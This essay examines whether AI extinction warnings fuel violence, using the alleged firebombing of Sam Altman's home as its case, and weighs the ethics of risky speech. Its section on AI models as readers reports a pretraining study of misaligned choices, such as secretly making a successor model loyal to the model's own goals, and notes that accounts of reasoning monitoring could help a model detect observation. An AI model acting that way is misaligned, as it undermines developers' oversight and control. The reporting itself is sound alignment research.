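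Because Kalmoe assigned the messages at random, his experiments are good evidence that the messages caused the effect, but they measured only answers to a questionnaire. Very few people who approve of political violence in a survey ever commit any. His experiments are still closer to the AI case than the studies of Rwanda and Germany, since researchers and campaigners do talk of fights and battles. They also concern wording, and a writer could easily delete the word "war" without changing a finding about an AI system.

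The study commentators have probably quoted most on this subject is much less reliable. In 2019 Ayal Feinberg, Regina Branton and Valerie Martinez-Ebers reported that counties that hosted a Trump rally in 2016 saw a 226% increase in hate incidents compared with similar counties that did not. Matthew Lilley and Brian Wheaton repeated the analysis for Hillary Clinton's rallies and found an even larger increase. Candidates hold rallies in populous counties, which also have more hate incidents. Once Lilley and Wheaton controlled for population, the effect of Trump's rallies was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

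Even a sound result would have been weak evidence that forecasts of extinction lead to violence, because Trump's rally speeches attacked opponents and immigrants. The same mistake would be easy to make with AI. San Francisco has unusually many AI companies, researchers, activists and executives, so warnings and threats would cluster there whether or not the warnings led to the threats.

### Does expecting the end of the world make people extreme?

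AI forecasts could make violence more likely mainly by changing what people believe. Someone convinced that everyone will soon die might accept measures they would otherwise reject. The psychologist Matthew Billet and colleagues surveyed North Americans about the end of the world. They found that people's views on how soon it will come and who or what will cause it help predict how serious they consider global risks and how extreme a response they support.

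These survey findings are relevant, but supporting an extreme response doesn't necessarily mean supporting violence. A worldwide ban on a technology is also extreme, and people can support one by voting. The surveys also show only correlations at one point in time, and people who already favour drastic action may be drawn to predictions that justify it.

*Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (Abrams, 2026) cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40 percent of Americans said they were living in the end times. That is more than a hundred million people, and hardly any of them attack anyone, which counts against alarming speech having a strong effect on violence. The comparison with people who fear AI is imperfect, because many of those polled presumably expect God to bring about the end and don't see it as something they should prevent. A more direct test would give randomly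 chosen readers the same AI forecast in several framings, with and without named culprits or a lawful remedy, and then ask which actions they find acceptable. Like Kalmoe's experiments, it would measure only attitudes, but it would at least test speech about AI.

### What is known about the suspect

Before the attack on Altman's home, Daniel Moreno-Gama, who has pleaded not guilty to it, spoke on the record about what he had read. Reporters for the podcast *The Last Invention* had noticed his question about violence in Stop AI's forum. When one of them asked him to elaborate, he said he was interested in "Luigi-ing some tech CEOs", according to Longview Investigations, the podcast's newsletter. He meant Luigi Mangione, who is charged with murdering the health insurance executive Brian Thompson.

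Andy Mills, the host of The Last Invention, interviewed Moreno-Gama in late January 2026 and released the recording after the attack as *Sam Altman's Attacker, In His Own Words* (2026). Moreno-Gama said he was in high school when ChatGPT came out and loved it at first. Then he came across videos by Yudkowsky, the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI safety campaigner Connor Leahy. He hoped Yudkowsky was wrong and looked for a good rebuttal, but thought the other side never engaged with the core arguments. He talked about the subject so much at home that his mother suggested joining an organisation, and he joined PauseAI's forum in 2024.

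He posted 34 messages there, fewer than two a month. (A PauseAI moderator began deleting them after the attack, as the group does for anyone it bans, but stopped when colleagues realised that investigators might need them.) By his own account, videos convinced him before he joined any group. His messages grew more urgent. The December 2025 message that Goldman reported began "We are close to midnight", and he also called AI development "a race to the grave", according to eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could 'Lead to Human Extinction'*.

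In the interview he asked for regulation and perhaps a limit on new data centres, and said that people must exhaust peaceful means before they even consider violence. When Mills asked whether they should stop extinction by whatever means necessary, he replied "no comment". He said that killing Altman would be unwise for practical reasons, because the companies had unlimited resources and one person would not have much effect. He said that he disagreed with what Mangione did, but found it interesting how many people had been able to excuse it.

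Authorities say the document he carried in April included the sentence "I must lead by example", according to *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026). The document also asked others to join him, and he emailed a version to his former college on the day of the attack, according to *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, 2026). If that is right, he may have answered his own objection from January by reasoning that although one attacker makes little difference, one who inspires imitators could make more. Mangione was the example of such an attacker, and AI researchers had nothing to do with his fame.

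At the first hearing, the suspect's public defender said that he was autistic and had been in a mental health crisis (Rodriguez, 2026, *Attorney says suspect in attack on OpenAI CEO's home was in midst*). Autism doesn't explain an attack, and defence lawyers have an obvious interest in raising a crisis, but the evidence for one has since become stronger. His parents also say that he was in crisis, according to SFist (2026), and in May the judge granted a mental health evaluation. In July the court heard that he had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, under which a defendant receives treatment instead of an ordinary prosecution, though the defence was not seeking it at that point. His lawyer told reporters that he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the attack, ABC7 San Francisco reported.

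The FBI calls the attack planned and targeted, but that doesn't rule out psychosis. Mills found him earnest and cogent in January, though Mills is a journalist and they spoke more than two months before the attack. A diagnosis made afterwards doesn't establish his state of mind in April either.

Warnings about AI shaped what he believed. He said so himself and named the people who had convinced him. The warnings very probably also explain why the target was an AI executive. It is less clear whether they made him violent. He had accepted the forecast by 2024 and seems to have done nothing violent for about two years, so the forecast alone can't explain why he turned violent in April. Illness, Mangione's example, despair about politics or encouragement from another person could have made the difference, alone or in some combination with the forecast.

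Looking only at the viewer who allegedly attacked somebody leaves out the many other people who watched the same videos. Comparing viewers with similar people who never watched them would be hard, because violence of this kind is extremely rare in both groups.

### How much can one attack show?

An example with invented numbers illustrates the difficulty. Suppose that without a certain warning, there would be an average of one attack on AI executives every ten years, and that the warning, if it is dangerous, raises this to one every two years. If an attack happens within a year of the warning, how strongly does that suggest the warning is dangerous?

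If attacks occur independently and at a steady rate, the number in a year follows a Poisson distribution. With an expected number λ, the chance of exactly one attack is λ × e^(−λ), where e is about 2.718. This gives 0.090 at the lower rate and 0.303 at the higher one. A single attack is therefore evidence for the higher rate, because it is about 3.4 times as likely at that rate.

A person's conclusion should also depend on what he believed before the attack. Someone who gave the dangerous-warning theory a 10% chance should now give it about 27%, and someone who was undecided should now give it about 77%. The attack is evidence for the theory, but it is too weak to make people agree if they disagreed beforehand. More years of observation change the ratio considerably.

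| Invented observation | What it favours |
|---|---|
| One attack in one year | Higher rate, 3.4 to 1 |
| Two attacks in one year | Higher rate, 17 to 1 |
| No attack in one year | Lower rate, 1.5 to 1 |
| One attack in two years | Higher rate, 2.2 to 1 |
| One attack in four years | Neither |

Even if the higher rate were correct, the evidence would take about seven and a half years on average to reach 20 to 1 in its favour. For a smaller effect, such as a rise from 0.1 to 0.15 attacks a year, one attack in the first year would favour the higher rate by only 1.4 to 1.

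Real attacks are harder to interpret than the example. People began counting only after the attack had happened, which makes the chosen year look more dangerous than a year picked in advance. Attacks may also inspire one another, particularly when the news covers them heavily, so a second one would not be independent evidence. Even a higher rate of attacks would not show what had caused the increase, because AI companies became much richer, more powerful and more unpopular in the same years that the warnings spread.

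Critics can't prove their case from the April attack, but that doesn't clear the researchers. In the example, the dangerous warning causes four extra attacks every ten years, which would be a serious harm that nobody could reliably detect for most of a decade.

### Rival explanations

Jordyn Abrams, who studies extremism at George Washington University, blames apocalyptic rhetoric for violence. Abrams argues that people who believe the end is near tolerate more risk and feel that ordinary moral rules no longer apply. Abrams points to the Islamic State, to white supremacists who want to hasten society's collapse, and to the Zizians, a small group linked to six deaths whose leader came to see AI as a threat to humanity. These cases show that violent groups often use apocalyptic ideas, but not how often such ideas lead to violence, because Abrams does not compare these groups with the many apocalyptic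 groups that stay peaceful. The Islamic State also told its followers whom to kill, so apocalyptic rhetoric alone may not explain its violence.

Abrams mostly has company leaders in mind, such as Altman and Elon Musk, and considers it "absolutely necessary" for them to be open about the risks. Abrams's remedy is a narrative based on facts instead of fear. This is sensible advice for someone who exaggerates, but it gives little guidance to a researcher whose honest reading of the facts is frightening.

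Other experts blame the industry's optimists. *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) reports that talk of AI adoption as inevitable and disruptive can create a sense of desperation. Moreno-Gama's interview offers some support for this. He complained that enthusiasts for faster development never gave the public a vote because they knew who would win. If helplessness drives people to violence, toning down the warnings would achieve little as long as executives kept saying that nobody can stop what they are building.

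A broader theory attributes violence to grievance. Mauro Lubrano distinguishes material grievances against technology, such as lost jobs and inequality, from the feeling that machines are eroding human identity and the fear that they threaten humanity's existence. Terrorism researchers who apply this theory to AI expect violence to become more likely when people suffer or foresee a harm and believe they cannot prevent it through politics. They usually add that such grievances are widespread and often justified, and that very few people who hold them will ever hurt anyone.

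This theory accounts best for the incidents that have nothing to do with extinction, including the shots at the Indianapolis councilman's house and most of the threats against local officials over data centres. It also fits the reaction to Thompson's killing. In an Emerson College poll taken about a week later, 41% of voters under 30 called the killing at least somewhat acceptable, although the anger at health insurers didn't come from warnings about extinction. But the theory covers so many grievances that it can explain almost any attack after the event, and it can't predict which of the millions of aggrieved people will act.

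The three explanations are compatible, and Moreno-Gama's case has elements of each. The grievance theory, though, suggests a specific way a warning could do harm. People who fear extinction fear something that has not happened yet, so their willingness to use violence would depend on both finding the forecast credible and believing that lawful action is hopeless. A researcher can't honestly make a sound forecast less credible. But the claim that lawful action is hopeless is separate from the forecast, and researchers who add it need to support it with its own evidence.

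## What other harm can come from AI risk claims?

Violence is the rarest misuse of a risk claim. Companies and governments can legally use warnings for their own ends. Warnings can also unintentionally harm the people who read them, or even the AI models trained on them.

### Warnings as advertising

A company that says its product could end humanity also implies that the product is extraordinarily powerful, and investors may care mainly about that power. One reason AI companies warn about their own technology, according to a 2024 article on the website Flux, is that pointing to a hypothetical threat costs them much less than dealing with the harm AI already does.

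Warnings could also help established companies by leading to rules that only they can afford to follow. If a law required every developer to spend $20 million on safety tests, OpenAI could easily pay, but a start-up with $10 million in the bank would have to close or sell itself.

Company leaders have long issued such warnings. Platformer traces them back to 2014, when Elon Musk said "We are summoning the demon". In 2015 Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In 2023 he, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that "Humanity needs to wake up".

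Altman wrote his post seven years before ChatGPT was released, so he can't have been advertising it, although a frightening account of the future can also help raise money for a laboratory. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines the charge premise by premise and offers a simpler explanation for the investment boom, which is that ChatGPT attracted the money and the faster development that followed made more people worry about extinction.

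OpenAI's lobbying also doesn't fit the theory about rules well. A company that wanted strict regulation to keep out competitors would have welcomed SB 1047, a California bill that set safety standards for the most advanced developers. OpenAI lobbied against it and also pressed the European Union to weaken its AI Act, according to Platformer. It did back an Illinois bill that would protect it from liability for serious harm if it had agreed to publish safety reports and had not caused the harm recklessly or intentionally. That bill favours AI companies, but Platformer does not report that OpenAI cited the risk of extinction to argue for it.

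Not everyone in the industry thinks that fear sells. In April 2026 OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, told staff that Anthropic's story was "built on fear" and that OpenAI's positive message would win. Dresser was attacking a competitor, and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called her description a caricature.

Employees reply that the fear is sincere. In his resignation note, Jacob Coxon wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026), a hostile history of the community that many of these warnings come from, reports that he gave up his shares by leaving two months before they vested. Evan Hubinger, who is still at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon within hours. Musk, who runs a competing laboratory, called the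 whole thing a psy-op.

Coxon's decision to give up his shares is good evidence that he meant what he said, but weaker evidence about the executives he left behind. Even a sincere warning can be good for business. Brad Gerstner, an investor in Anthropic, praised the company's caution over its Mythos model, and his praise was useful to the company whether or not anyone there had planned it. But a company would be misusing such a warning if it cited it as a reason for the public to let the company regulate itself.

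### A reason to race

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of an AI race could be dangerous even if nobody was seriously racing yet. Such talk could make careful deliberation harder and help start a real race, in which developers would have reason to neglect safety.

Warnings can contribute to a race between countries to build advanced AI if officials believe that it will be immensely powerful but ignore the claim that nobody would be able to control it. They may then conclude that their own country must have it first. The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* does not support this reasoning, since "anyone" includes one's own government. A warning that a hostile state could use AI to dominate others supports it much more.

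Analogies can have the same effect. In 2025 Altman compared the effort to build superhuman AI to the Manhattan Project, and spoke of scientists who look at their creation and ask what they have done. He was expressing unease, but the Manhattan Project was also a government programme to build a weapon before the enemy did, so the comparison could also encourage governments to race for AI.

Examples of governments using security powers in AI policy are easy to find, but it is much harder to show that a risk claim was the reason. Daniel Boguslaw recounts in *The American Prospect* that early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic said publicly that the Department of War had threatened to label it a "supply chain risk", a designation reserved for US adversaries. The department had also threatened to force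 the removal of the safeguards under the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry. Anthropic pointed out that the department was treating the company as a danger to national security while treating its model as essential to it. Neither threat depends on the idea that AI might escape human control.

The official response to the Mythos result was much more clearly connected to a risk claim. According to Platformer, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned AI executives about the security of their models before the release, and officials urged Wall Street banks to test Mythos internally. This seems a proper use of the finding, because if a model can find security holes in widely used software, banks have good reason to look for them first.

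Another proposal would classify AI as critical infrastructure, like water and electricity. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, urged the Trump administration to adopt it, arguing that losing AI systems could gravely damage the country. Boguslaw fears that the label would give AI companies more access to federal intelligence, and that officials might then treat ordinary opponents of AI as extremists. He has no example of this yet, though exaggerated threats did help governments extend their powers after 2001.

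### Lawful critics as suspects

The argument that warnings cause violence can also be misused. Companies and police could use it to justify watching everyone who fears extinction from AI, on the grounds that any of them might become violent.

In September 2026 Boguslaw reported that Anthropic was building an extensive system to monitor activists who oppose rapid AI development. His evidence included a job advertisement for an intelligence specialist to "identify, assess, track, and investigate" global threats. The threats listed were geopolitical instability, terrorism, crime, activism and attacks by foreign states on the AI industry.

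He also cited a 2025 podcast interview with two members of Anthropic's security staff. One recalled that Samdesk, a company that sells alerts about developing incidents, had given Anthropic about an hour's notice that a protest would start early. Security staff then took a visiting executive into a hotel by the service entrance. The other interviewee described a goal of "proactive and predictive and preventative" work against threats, which Boguslaw calls a "pre-crime" approach.

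Anthropic did not answer his request for comment. In July it had told *The Wall Street Journal* that it tracked worrying behaviour through a "person-of-interest process" to notice escalation early. It also defended reporting a user to the police after he told Claude, its chatbot, that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and had Amodei "in his sights". Anthropic banned his account but refused to show officers the messages, citing its internal policy. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as telling *The San Francisco Standard*, "This is our safeguards process working as intended". The man said he had been joking, and by 4 September police had not arrested him.

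Some of the headlines overstate these facts. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic To Track Anti-AI Activists Before Crime Using 'Predictive' Surveillance* (2026) acknowledges that there is no evidence that Anthropic can predict who will commit crimes, or that it investigated individuals at the protest or reported them to the police. Anthropic forbids customers from using its models for predictive policing, and nothing suggests that it used Claude to follow the protest.

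Using a service entrance doesn't silence anyone, and a man who says he has a rifle and names a target has gone well beyond criticism. Anthropic also reported a woman in Florida who had threatened to attack a sheriff's office, which suggests it reports threats of violence in general rather than opposition to AI. Campaigners have better reason to worry that a list including terrorism and crime also includes "activism", which is lawful. They may also share Brinsa's concern that Anthropic has not published a threshold for going to the police.

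Companies may also have an incentive to report too much. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, has some sympathy for Anthropic, because a company that keeps quiet could face heavy liability if a crime follows. But he predicts in Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* (2026) that as AI companies become more hated, they will face more pressure to "over-disclose", even when they know that some of the people they report are harmless.

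In another case, the pressure fell directly on a lawful critic. Platformer reported that OpenAI had a sheriff deliver a subpoena to the home of a nonprofit advocate who supported SB 53, a California transparency bill. The company was trying to find out whether Musk was directing or influencing nonprofits, so its stated reason was a dispute with a competitor, not security.

Amodei wrote in August 2026 that the public's negative view of AI came mainly from "a crisis of trust" and not from warnings by AI leaders. If he is right, reports that his company watches activists will probably make the problem worse.

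### Distraction from present harms

Another complaint is that people who worry about extinction stop worrying about the harm AI does now, such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that in 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords said exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, although its committee did not rule out catastrophe.

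Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested for this distraction effect in three online experiments with 10,800 participants, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. Some participants saw five headlines about existential risks, each with a short introductory text. Others saw headlines about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* to keep the style the same across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes and, in the later studies, how likely those outcomes were and how much impact they would have.

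The headlines about existential risks raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which people in every group rated as more likely than existential ones.

One result did point towards distraction. In the second study, people who had read about existential risks rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests a few will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the P value was 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The larger third study, with 4,800 participants, found a difference of 0.11 points in the opposite direction, too small to distinguish from zero.

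Hoes and Gilardi do not seem to have hoped to vindicate the people who issue the warnings, since Hoes announced the result in a post that referred to "sci-fi doom". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* objects to that phrase but accepts the finding, arguing that one worry about AI usually adds to others. The first study offers some support for this, because the headlines about existential risks also made people think AI more capable of immediate harm. The third study found a smaller increase, which was not statistically significant after the correction.

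In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concludes only that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. This caution is justified because a survey participant can rate every danger nine out of ten, but a parliament has limited time and a funder has a limited budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the result as evidence about individuals that leaves open the effects on funding, expertise and regulation. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas make documented harms less visible.

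To test that, researchers could compare what legislatures and funders spent on present harms before and after the 2023 statement on extinction. The comparison would be hard to interpret, because ChatGPT had come out only a few months earlier and increased interest in every kind of harm from AI.

### Despair

Readers can also harm themselves by acting on a forecast, for example by giving up their education because they see no future in which to use it. The forecast may not justify this. Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade still allows for a nearly 90% chance of survival, so someone who plans only for extinction is ignoring the more likely outcome.

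No one knows how often this happens. Psychologists have studied climate anxiety, but the evidence on AI anxiety is mostly anecdotal. Hoes and Gilardi asked about feelings towards AI in their second study but did not report the result in their article.

Duncan describes an annual winter ceremony held in a Berkeley music hall in December 2025. Nearly five hundred people attended, some of them employees of AI organisations. The organiser, Raymond Arnold, put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 50%. At the darkest point of the evening he told the audience, "I don't think we're gonna make it". He had worried beforehand that the ceremony did not help people think about extinction in a healthy way, and had arranged for them to sit together around a fire afterwards.

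People who attend such an event already take the danger very seriously, so researchers can't learn from them how a warning affects an ordinary reader. Attendees may also find the company comforting. To measure distress, researchers would have to follow people for some time after they read a warning and compare them with similar people who read something else. They would also need to separate lasting harm from ordinary fear, which can be a reasonable response to a credible warning.

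### AI models as readers

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, a stage called pretraining. They then train it to be a helpful assistant. The collection includes a lot of writing about AI, from novels about murderous computers to research papers on deceptive models. Some researchers suspect that a model learns from this writing how an AI is supposed to behave, and then behaves that way. They call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

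This would be a side effect of publishing risk claims rather than a misuse of them, because nobody uses the claims to harm anyone and human readers may have understood them perfectly.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues ran the first controlled test in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). They compared four versions of a small model with 6.9 billion parameters. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most of the material about AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. These documents showed AI systems in dangerous situations, behaving badly for one version and well for the other.

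The researchers then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model must design its successor and can either give it the goals the developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. Some scenarios closely matched the synthetic documents, while others came from textbooks and covered situations that the researchers had written no documents for.

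| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, scenarios matched to the documents | Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The extra documents about bad behaviour had a modest effect, and only on the scenarios they matched. A model that chose at random would pick the misaligned action half the time, so 45% and 51% are both close to chance. Removing text about AI had a bigger effect. But the filter flagged about 9% of the pretraining data, including passages about fictional villains such as the computer HAL 9000, so the comparison can't show how much alignment research contributed.

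Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same further training as assistants. After this, the model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI made fewer misaligned choices than the model trained on ordinary text, possibly because a model with a clearer picture of bad behaviour is easier to train out of it. But some of the harm lasted when the researchers added such documents only late in pretraining. The benefit of the positive documents also lasted. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on them chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

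These models were far weaker than the leading ones, and answering a multiple-choice question differs from carrying out a long task. Tice and colleagues could not afford to repeat the training runs to see how much the results vary by chance, and they left out some of the methods that large companies use to train assistants. The effect in a current commercial model could be larger or smaller.

Even if the effect is large, it gives researchers little reason to keep quiet. Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and many of those good examples describe an AI that considers a harmful action before rejecting it. Developers can add such documents near the end of pretraining, though this lowers average performance on standard tests by two to four percentage points. A detailed account of how developers monitor a model's reasoning is a harder case, because it might help the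 model work out when someone is watching. Tice and colleagues suggest that developers may need to filter such material out of the training data, which would leave it available to human readers.

Framing could do more about some of these harms than others.

| Actor | Misuse or side effect | Strength of evidence | Could framing change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Using warnings as advertising, or to argue for favourable rules | Good that leaders issue warnings, weak that they do so for profit | Partly, by separating the finding from claims about whom to trust |
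| Governments | Racing to build AI, or extending security powers | Weak, because the known cases lack a clear link to risk claims | Partly, by saying whether the danger depends on who controls the AI |
| Companies and police | Treating lawful critics as suspects | Good that Anthropic monitors protests, weak that it suppresses them | Very little |
| Legislators and funders | Neglecting present harms | Fairly good evidence against distraction in individuals, little about institutions | Perhaps, by mentioning present harms too |
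| Frightened readers | Giving up on their own future | Anecdotes | Probably, by stating the chance of survival and what people can do |
| AI models | None, since this is a side effect of training | Good for small models, unknown for the largest | Yes, but developers can do more through their choice of training text |

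## When is a writer responsible for what a reader does?

People who disagree about responsibility for the attack on Altman's home are often answering different questions. Suppose a researcher publishes a forecast that AI will probably cause a catastrophe. The danger is real and the evidence supports the estimate, but one of the forecast's ten million readers attacks an executive. People could ask whether the forecast contributed to the attack, whether the researcher could have foreseen it, whether he is to blame, and whether anyone may stop him from publishing such forecasts.

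Wright distinguishes contributing to an attack from being morally responsible for it. He compares Yudkowsky with Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, who has given $50 million to a political fund that fights AI regulation. Wright suspects that the sight of rich people blocking regulation may have done as much to provoke the attacker as Yudkowsky's arguments did, but he holds neither man morally responsible. Anyone who thinks that contributing to an attack is enough for blame would have to consider blaming Brockman too.

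Whether the researcher could have foreseen the attack depends on how specific the prediction has to be. He couldn't have known which reader would attack, or when. But if each of ten million readers independently had a one in ten million chance of turning violent because of the forecast, the chance of at least one attack would be about 63%. With 10,000 readers, it would be about 0.1%. The individual risk is invented, and nobody knows the real one, but the example shows why someone writing a bestseller has more to consider than someone writing for colleagues. The general possibility of such violence is also known. Robert Pape, a political scientist at the University of Chicago who studies political violence, said after the attack that violence related to AI would not surprise him, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

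Still, almost anything that ten million people read, even a novel or a sermon, could prompt one of them to do harm. If foreseeing this were enough for blame, every popular writer would be guilty.

### Mill and the corn dealer

John Stuart Mill gave the best-known example of words that are dangerous only in some settings. In *On Liberty* (1859), he considered the opinion that corn dealers are "starvers of the poor". He thought the state should not interfere when it appeared in the press, but could justly punish someone for delivering it to an excited mob outside a corn dealer's house. Nick Cohen explains in *The Spectator* that many people at the time saw corn dealers as monsters who raised prices out of greed, and that the authorities worried about food riots.

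In the same sentence, Mill also allows punishment for handing out the opinion to the mob on a placard, so he was not distinguishing speech from writing. The political theorist Jeffrey Howard, in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Freedom of Speech*, explains the distinction by the time available for discussion. The state may step in if harm would follow before anybody could reply. If there is time to reply, Mill wants the opinion left alone, even though he accepts that it may do harm, because he thinks the benefits of open argument outweigh the harm.

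By this test, the state must not restrict the forecast, because its ten million readers come across it at different times, mostly at home, and can look up what its critics say. The state could have grounds to stop someone from reading the same text aloud to an angry crowd outside an executive's house.

Mill's reasoning applies less well to a true forecast than to a false opinion about corn dealers, because public argument is supposed to expose the error before it does damage, and a true forecast contains no error. A reader like Moreno-Gama, who said he had found no good rebuttal of Yudkowsky, needs an answer to the further conclusion that violence is permissible or would help, and critics who attack only the forecast don't give him one.

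Mill was also discussing punishment. He says the newspaper should be free to print the opinion, and a person can agree with that and still think the opinion's author was careless or malicious.

### Scanlon on persuasion

The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon wanted a firmer protection of expression than Mill's, one that didn't depend on free discussion being useful. In a 1972 essay he proposed the Millian Principle, under which a state may never cite two kinds of harm as a reason for restricting expression. The first is the harm people suffer by coming to hold false beliefs. The second is the harm people do because someone's words convinced them that a harmful act was worth performing.

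MIT OpenCourseWare's teaching notes, *Scanlon's "A Theory of Freedom of Expression"* (2012), set out Scanlon's argument, which starts from the premise that a legitimate state has only as much authority as citizens could accept while still seeing themselves as equal, autonomous and rational. Autonomous people decide for themselves what to believe and how to weigh reasons for acting. They could not let the state hide arguments from them on the ground that they might be persuaded. If they did, they could no longer rely on their own judgement, even about whether to obey a particular law.

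The attack by the forecast's reader is a harm of the second kind. He attacked because he came to think that an attack was worth carrying out, so on Scanlon's principle the state could not cite the attack as a reason to ban the forecast, even if it could prove conclusively that the forecast led to the attack. This would hold even if the forecast were false, so in this respect Scanlon's principle protects more than Angove's truth condition does.

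Scanlon's principle does not cover words that give people the means to do what they already wanted to do, such as instructions for making nerve gas. The MIT notes raise the question of whether giving someone a means can be clearly distinguished from giving them a reason. Telling a bank robber that a certain bank has lax security could be either. An executive's home address is easier to classify as a means, because it gives nobody a reason to attack him but would greatly help someone who had already decided to.

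The notes also contain an objection to Scanlon's appeal to ordinary ideas of responsibility. He thought that people naturally hold an adviser less responsible for a crime than an accomplice who supplies the means. That seems right for someone who mentions in passing that banks have money, but wrong for someone who spends a month talking a reluctant friend into a robbery. Many people would blame that person at least as much as the getaway driver.

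Scanlon later gave up the argument but still defended some of what it was meant to protect. In *Why Not Base Free Speech on Autonomy or Democracy?*, Scanlon (2011) calls the appeal to autonomy a mistake because it is "implausibly broad". If preventing false beliefs could never justify a restriction, it could not justify a law against false advertising. In *Comment on Baker's autonomy and free speech*, he adds that the concept of autonomy is not helpful. He starts instead from people's interests in being heard, in having access to information and opinion, and in living in a society where others enjoy both. He then asks whether giving the government a particular power would threaten those interests.

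His conclusion about political speech has hardly changed. He still thinks governments can't restrict it on the grounds that it will lead citizens to false beliefs, since people have an important interest in making up their own minds and a government with that power would clearly threaten it. A forecast about a technology that governments could regulate is political speech. But he now bases the protection on a comparison of interests, and safety is one of them. According to Howard, critics have objected since 1980 that autonomous people also have an interest in not being murdered by someone a speaker has incited.

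Godfrey-Smith (2026) still uses the 1972 argument to support broad tolerance of expression, while noting that Scanlon has mostly disowned it. An argument can be sound even after its author abandons it, but anyone who revives this one needs to answer the point about advertising.

The argument also assumes that the audience can weigh reasons. If Moreno-Gama was psychotic at the time of the attack, as his lawyer says, his choice to attack with a firebomb after watching the videos was not fully free. Illness can reduce a reader's guilt without adding to the guilt of a writer who didn't know about it.

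### A duty of care towards third parties

Lawyers and philosophers often hold that a second person's free choice breaks the link between the first person's act and the harm that followed. This idea, called intervening agency, explains why a locksmith who teaches an evening class isn't responsible when one of his students burgles a house. The second person's choice usually protects the first, but not when the first had good reason to expect that particular choice. The locksmith would lose that protection if he carried on with the lesson after the student told him about the plan.

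Inazu (2025), in *Incitement, Enthusiasm, and the Dangers of Negligent Protest*, stresses that speakers usually know little about what their listeners will do. Listeners choose whether to act, and their choices help determine what the words come to mean. The longer the gap between the words and the act, the less a speaker can predict. A writer whose book stays in print for years has this problem with nearly all his readers.

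The main rival view is that a writer has duties to the people readers might hurt. In *Should we ban dangerous speech?*, Howard (2018) argues that people have a duty not to engage in speech that risks inspiring others to harm the innocent, unless they have a compelling reason. His example is Dylann Roof, who murdered nine people at a black church in Charleston in 2015. Roof's manifesto pointed to a website that documented crimes by black Americans against white Americans and presented black people as inherently dangerous. Howard says only that, for all anyone knows, Roof might not have acquired his views without such sites.

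Much of what the website reported could have been accurate. But even if every crime on it had really happened, the selection would have misled readers about black Americans in general. Someone can therefore breach Howard's duty by the way he chooses and arranges true statements.

The ten-million-reader forecast also risks inspiring harm, so under Howard's duty the researcher needs a compelling reason to publish it. Warning people about a catastrophe they might still prevent is among the most compelling reasons, but it has to justify what this particular publication adds. According to The AI Daily Brief's *AI Populism Turns Violent* (2026), AI safety researcher Andrew Critch argued after the attack that activism by non-experts now achieves little, because experts are already discussing the risks, and does serious harm by provoking violent outbreaks. His premise is debatable, since politicians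 also respond to how many voters care about a subject. But he is right that the first report of a danger is easier to justify than its hundredth repetition to the same audience.

The reason for publishing a warning also has to justify its wording. Suppose the researcher could choose between two versions of the forecast that give readers the same information, but one adds that the executives are murderers. The danger from AI justifies publishing the forecast but not the additional risk from the insult, because readers would learn about the danger just as well without it. A duty to avoid such wording doesn't require the researcher to hide or weaken his findings.

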